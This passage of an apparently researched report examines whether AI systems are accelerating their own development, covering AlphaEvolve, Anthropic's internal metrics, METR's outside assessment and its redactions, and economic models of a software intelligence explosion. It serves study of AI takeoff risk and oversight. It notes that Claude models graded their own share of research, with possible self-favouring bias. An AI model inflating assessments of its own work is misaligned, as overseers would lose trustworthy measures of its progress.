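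Scaffold redesign also seems to add less when the starting agent is better. When Liu and colleagues started from a much stronger agent, the Mendel Gödel Machine gained only 10 points and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 5. The decline may be less steep than it looks, because the faulty problems leave high-scoring agents less room to improve and these systems had smaller budgets. Still, an agent that could edit only its scaffold would probably soon run out of large gains. To keep improving, it would need to help make a better base model, which takes far more computing than any of these experiments used.

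## Measurements from inside AI laboratories

AI companies do have that much computing power, and they already use their models to help build new ones. At this scale, a whole development process changes, in which many people choose goals, run experiments and decide what to release. Nobody can copy such a process and run it twice, so the evidence comes mainly from company records, staff surveys, benchmark trends and one long inspection by outsiders.

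### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It works like genetic improvement, except that language models write the changes. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that a computer can run. AlphaEvolve then gives Google's Gemini models some earlier versions with their scores, tests the changes they generate, and stores the results for later rounds.

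One of the programs AlphaEvolve changed helps to train Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which Google's chips do by dividing them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of a set of matrix shapes collected from real use, and the researchers kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work.

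These two figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

In the training case, a Gemini model proposed the change, a timer measured its speed, and Google used the change to train later Gemini models. A 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but there is no sign that it made that model better at finding further savings. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and note that the feedback takes months.

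### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published much broader measures. The first five in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which appeared in June 2026, and the last from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic's count |
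| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's count |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model |
| Suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | A Claude model that saw how the work ended |
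| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude models |

The first two rows measure quantity, so they have the same weakness as code counts at ordinary firms. Anthropic itself writes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The third row comes closest to the equal-budget test of an improver. Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. If the models had similar budgets, Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better at improving this program than Claude Opus 4 had been a year before. The test doesn't show why, because Anthropic's staff had trained the newer model with more computing power and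 better methods. A 52-fold gain on a small program also wouldn't carry over to a real training run, where engineers have already removed much of the waste.

The next-step test concerns judgement, which Anthropic considers Claude's main remaining weakness in research. Anthropic took 129 working sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. The rise from 51% to 64% between two models is more informative than the 64% score alone, because both models faced the same moments. The 64% score doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers, since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

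Anthropic also had Claude agents run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

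Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of research is hard to interpret. "Leading" still means working under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so a shared bias towards Claude's work could raise the figure. Such a bias is less likely to explain the whole rise from under 1% in six months, unless the kind of work or the way the models judged it also changed.

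### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, announcing that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities.

The definition allows a lot of human help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would require much more independence.

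### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic's records when it studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff members. According to an Associated Press report on KSL, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

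METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The result surprised some close observers. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

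### How METR reached its estimate

METR started with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the scores of Anthropic's models began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR estimated the later rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

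The plot includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including them changes the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

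METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic was using more training compute each year, but it had also done so before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up too. METR is confident that compute was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long.

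METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI use alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR believes that AI's share has grown, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR could measure the change in the index, but it reached the 80% partly by ruling out other explanations, which works only if it thought of all the important ones. Interviews and surveys also supported the estimate, but nobody could test it directly, because there was no way to observe the same year at Anthropic without Claude.

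Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described signs that this might change soon. METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

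### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it, and the METR team disagreed among themselves.

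Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

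### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and Claude may have improved less at other work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR contrasts easily graded tasks with "messy" ones that are harder to define. The difference can be large even in programming. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

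The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. If the usual rate were 12 points a year instead of the 10 in the example above, 19 points would be a speed-up of only 1.6 times. METR gives Anthropic's non-AI sources of progress as another reason the acceleration might be smaller than it seems or owe less to AI.

Other evidence suggests that the estimate is too low. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. The pace could also increase again if Anthropic automates more of its research.

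A useful assistant might nearly double a company's pace once, from 10 points a year to 19, with no further increase. If the gains compounded, the pace would keep rising with each generation of models. METR's headline estimate compares one earlier period with one later period, so it would take several more generations of models to distinguish a one-time increase from compounding gains.

### Anthropic's threshold

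Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more compute or other resources, caused the acceleration.

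Anthropic's published position changed over a few months. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public risk report had understated the acceleration.

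*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued after METR published its assessment. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gives Anthropic's uncertain judgement that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading. The filing is partly a forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's figure.

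Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, which he published in September. On his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. Naam wrote before METR's assessment and about a different company, but his point is relevant to the gap METR identified between tasks that are easy to grade and research as people actually do it.

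The measured rate of progress may also depend on the index, even for the same models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and long tasks for agents, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to difficult mathematics. Todd thinks programming matters more for starting a feedback loop, which would make Anthropic's index the better guide to whether such a loop is starting.

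### Feeling faster and working faster

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. In March 2026 the company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, informal Slack polls gave an average of about 12 times for the best unreleased model, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

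METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent on work that AI can do 12 times faster and five waiting for experiments to finish. With AI, the project would take about 5.4 weeks, a speedup of only 1.8 times. The even split is invented, but it shows how a 12-fold gain for employees could be consistent with a roughly twofold gain for the company.

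People can also misjudge their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

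That result comes from expert developers using early-2025 tools on familiar code, so it doesn't mean that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers in late 2026. It still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helped at all, even when they have just finished the task, and impressions formed over months may be no more accurate.

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, developers from the first trial seemed to finish about 18% sooner with AI and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both estimates were also consistent with a slight slowdown. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks on which they expected it to help most. The hourly pay had also fallen from $150 to $50. METR (2026) says the true speedup is probably larger than estimated and warns that the trial is likely to be missing the most active users of AI.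 A fair comparison group becomes harder to find as more people depend on the tools.

Surveys don't solve this problem. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The workers put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

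Another approach is to start with the code that people produced and work out how much more research it could support. Thomas Kwa, in a July note for METR (2026), applied standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. One of them, the Cobb–Douglas model, gives

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic.

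His argument assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before. If half of the new code were padding, the effective increase would be fourfold and the gain in output would fall to a factor of 2. The model also concerns individual researchers, so its result can't be compared directly with METR's estimate for the company. Still, it suggests that a large gain is possible, and it doesn't rely on the staff polls.

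### How new the feedback is

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks AI systems have been helping to develop later ones for years. In one well-documented example from 2024, Meta used Llama 2 to label text by quality, then used those labels to train the classifiers that selected training data for Llama 3. People designed that process, and the older model did one narrow job within it.

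If Thickstun is right, the existence of a loop is a poor sign that anything has changed, and its strength matters more. A laboratory could measure that strength by giving matched teams the same research project and computing budget, but giving some teams last year's model and others this year's. This would repeat the equal-budget test on a larger scale, without relying on memory or a benchmark trend. It would be expensive, though, and developers' reluctance to work with weaker tools might spoil it.

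Outsiders can't run such a test or easily check the measurements that companies already make. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), the policy research organisation RAND drew attention to what laboratories do not disclose. Its senior researcher Rachel Steratore argues in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. The material METR examined gives some idea of what the public can't see. Outsiders see progress late without scores for unreleased models, and they need records of compute and staff to separate the effect of AI from that of a bigger budget.

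Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions and keeps its models' architecture secret from them.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The rule could still produce useful evidence if Anthropic published how much its capability research slowed during those two weeks.

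## Models of whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

To study whether gains like Anthropic's will compound, economists usually start with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. For software, it fits on one line:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × *L*^*k*

*A* is software efficiency, *t* is time and *L* is research effort. *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. A team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year if *b* were zero, but by a shrinking percentage if *b* is above zero. *k* measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. The returns to software research, *r*, equal *k*/*b*.

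### The same equation with and without feedback

When people write the software, the equation does not determine *L*. If the team stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^*b* times as long as the last. If the team grows steadily, software efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast as the team, so researchers can estimate *r* by comparing the two growth rates.

When the software does the research, *L* rises with *A*. In the simplest case, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(*b* − *k*) times as long as the last. With *k* = 1 and a first doubling of 6 months, the results are:

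| Who does the research | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team of constant size | 1.2 | 1.78 times | 5 years | 206 years |
| The software | 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months | 27 years |
| The software | 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| The software | 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |

Feedback makes an enormous difference in the two rows where *r* is 1.2, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion. When *r* is 0.7, each version of the software does more research than the last, yet progress slows because each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, while the number of AI researchers only doubles. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs only 1.8 times as much, so progress speeds up. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one holds in both cases.

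Progress that fades can still be fast at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

The acceleration in the last row of the table can't continue for ever either, because the doublings become so short that the equation produces infinitely many of them within 55 months. A fixed set of computers can do only so much, however good its software. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall, so "explosion" here means a temporary period of acceleration.

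### Estimating the returns

The estimate Forethought trusts most is Epoch AI's for image-recognition programs. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training these programs doubled about 1.4 times. The plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4, or wider if researcher numbers are a poor measure of effort. Epoch AI's central estimates for other software were 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

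None of these figures describes an AI that does its own research on a fixed set of computers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore adjusts the 1.4 in several steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
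| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
| Some of the easier improvements are used up before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct estimate of *r*. The later rows combine some data with a lot of judgement, and the final figure is close enough to 1 that small changes matter. In the second row, Forethought multiplied *r* by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would lower the final figure to about 1.0. Forethought's full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and it estimates about a 60% chance that progress speeds up after AI takes over the research.

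### Forethought's forecasts

The model also depends on how much faster progress becomes on the day AI takes over the research. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It estimates that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers surveyed gave higher figures, equivalent to about 10 times when asked directly and 28 times when asked about separate sources of speed-up. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may find the easy improvements first.

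Forethought then ran the model many times with values drawn from its ranges. AI made more than three years of ordinary progress within one year in about 60% of the runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. Ordinary progress includes the gains from larger computers, which Forethought counts as half the total. Since the model holds computers constant, software has to make six years' worth of its ordinary progress in one year to pass the three-year mark.

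These forecasts depend more on the initial jump than on later acceleration. A constant sixfold speed-up would pass the three-year mark, and a constant twentyfold one would pass the ten-year mark. Forethought's range for the initial jump gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold speed-up and a 17% chance of at least a twentyfold one, almost the same as its forecasts for the two marks. The runs that later accelerate and those that fade seem to roughly cancel out.

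Later acceleration matters less partly because Forethought sets *k* at about 0.3 rather than 1. The lower value makes progress speed up more gradually, though *r* still determines whether it speeds up at all. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the table above.

The distance to the physical limit is even harder to estimate. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to take over the research takes about 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. It then guesses how far better data and algorithms could improve on the brain, which brings the total further gain in efficiency to between a million-fold and ten million billion-fold. It also assumes that *r* falls steadily with each doubling of efficiency, reaching zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings.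 In the middle of Forethought's range, acceleration would therefore end after efficiency had risen about 70-fold. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against trusting the exact numbers.

### Whether experiments hold back the researchers

A company with a million AI researchers but no extra computers might have them queueing to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined this objection using the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. Suppose that research effort depends equally on both and the amount of compute stays fixed. Multiplying the number of researchers would then multiply research effort as follows:

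| Increase in researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case an unchanging human team would eventually cause an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to be above 1. Forethought's model sets *σ* at exactly 1.

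Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries during those years. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, one can probably substitute easily for the other. The estimate was *σ* = 2.58, well above the threshold.

But the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, and those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments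 must be nearly as large as the biggest models.

The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. If the true fraction was different but constant, this would affect their results little, but if it changed over time, the results could be badly wrong.

Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if such experiments remain informative as the largest models grow. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or work on prompts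 and scaffolds, which need little compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second model includes such extrapolation from small experiments to large ones. Being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the size gives researchers a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to remove it.

Training a large model takes computing power and may also take several months. Forethought suggests using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times faster and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. When Forethought included this tradeoff in its simulations, the forecasts barely changed.

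### Felten and Lambert on slower growth

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that even rapid exponential growth need not be an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, without changing the basic nature of human life. People value things like health, and each doubling of computing power improves health only a little.

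Felten's main evidence came from chess. For more than 30 years, both computers and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line. If designing machines follows the same pattern, an AI's intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. It would then grow barely faster than linearly. In the model above with *k* = 1, this is close to *r* = 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

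However, the straight line depends partly on how people measure chess skill. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1. At 400 points the odds are 10 to 1, and at 800 points they are 100 to 1, so progress that is linear in ratings is exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much a better machine would add to research. Felten also ruled out faster-than-exponential growth, arguing that the growth rate can't become infinite, but the rate can rise for several years without becoming infinite.

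Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a straighter line too, but for practical reasons. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, his March 2026 essay, accepts that AI models have become central to developing new ones. He argues that an explosion also requires each round to bring bigger gains than the last, without growing losses along the way. He sees three sources of loss:

- **Narrow research.** AI agents are good at improving a single score. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with better scores is not always more useful.
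- **Too many similar agents.** One researcher can use three or four agents well, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas.
- **Money and politics.** People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Estimates of *r* from past data already include the duplicated work of human researchers, so Lambert's second point would lower *r* only if AI agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. That is plausible for copies of the same model, but his evidence is experience rather than measurements. His third point concerns a choice companies could make differently.

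Some experimental evidence points to rapidly diminishing returns. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to make a program train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 in human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the program. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The program was already highly optimised, so few easy improvements were left. Most AI research has more room for improvement, though a self-improving AI would eventually run short of easy gains too.

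Until AI can do all the research, the tasks left to people may limit how fast it progresses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by treating research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. More efficient AI gets more done on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI also reduces the share that only people can do. The model leaves out compute shortages by design, so it complements Whitfill and Wu's work.

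### Measuring the whole loop

In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, used recent data to ask whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their central loop has three links:

1. **Research to efficiency.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. This figure, 1, corresponds to *r*.
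2. **Efficiency to capability.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. **Capability to research.** More capable models increase research effort by an unknown amount.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must lead to another doubling of research effort, or about 15% more effort for each ECI point.

The paper then roughly estimates the third link. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers' work. For the later gain, the paper uses the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey on Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Even this is probably too high, because staff estimates tend to run high and labour is only part of research effort. The estimate also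 combines Mythos Preview's gain with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

A loop this weak can still speed up progress. At 9% a point, each doubling of efficiency from outside the loop leads to about 0.56 of a further doubling, then 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total that approaches 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 doublings. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled could therefore be right even if the loop can't sustain itself.

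The 9% is also an average, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the true figure has probably been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest ECI points may therefore help researchers more than the first few did, and the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

Self-improvement might speed up AI progress only briefly if AI can improve just some of the steps in training and the others come to account for most of the cost. Progress could also speed up on tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but not much in the rest of the economy.

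Revenue adds a slower feedback loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more computers and data, which help to make better models. The economists' main calculation leaves this loop out, so the whole system could become self-sustaining even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

### Measurements that would change the answer

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which earlier studies put anywhere from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Keeping the other figures fixed gives these thresholds:

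| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | First link (*r*) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With sixfold progress a year, the threshold would be about the same as the paper's estimate of 9%, and with tenfold progress the loop would already be self-sustaining. The paper cites the tenfold figure as one estimate of progress across all of AI development, but uses the threefold one. In a note for METR (2026), two of its authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

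Faster growth in research effort would instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means research effort grew fivefold a year rather than threefold, while efficiency still tripled, the threshold rises to about 23%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether effort grew that fast, because OpenAI hasn't published how much it spends on running these models compared with researchers and experiments.

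The third link is the most uncertain, according to the same note. Staff surveys measure how much AI helps people, but the calculation depends on how much research effort each extra point of capability adds. The economists suggest a randomised trial to measure the benefit of more capable models. They also propose giving teams random amounts of labour and compute to help settle whether experiments hold researchers back. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

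The first link will become harder to measure if progress keeps speeding up. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives *r* only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that efficiency growth there may no longer be steady.
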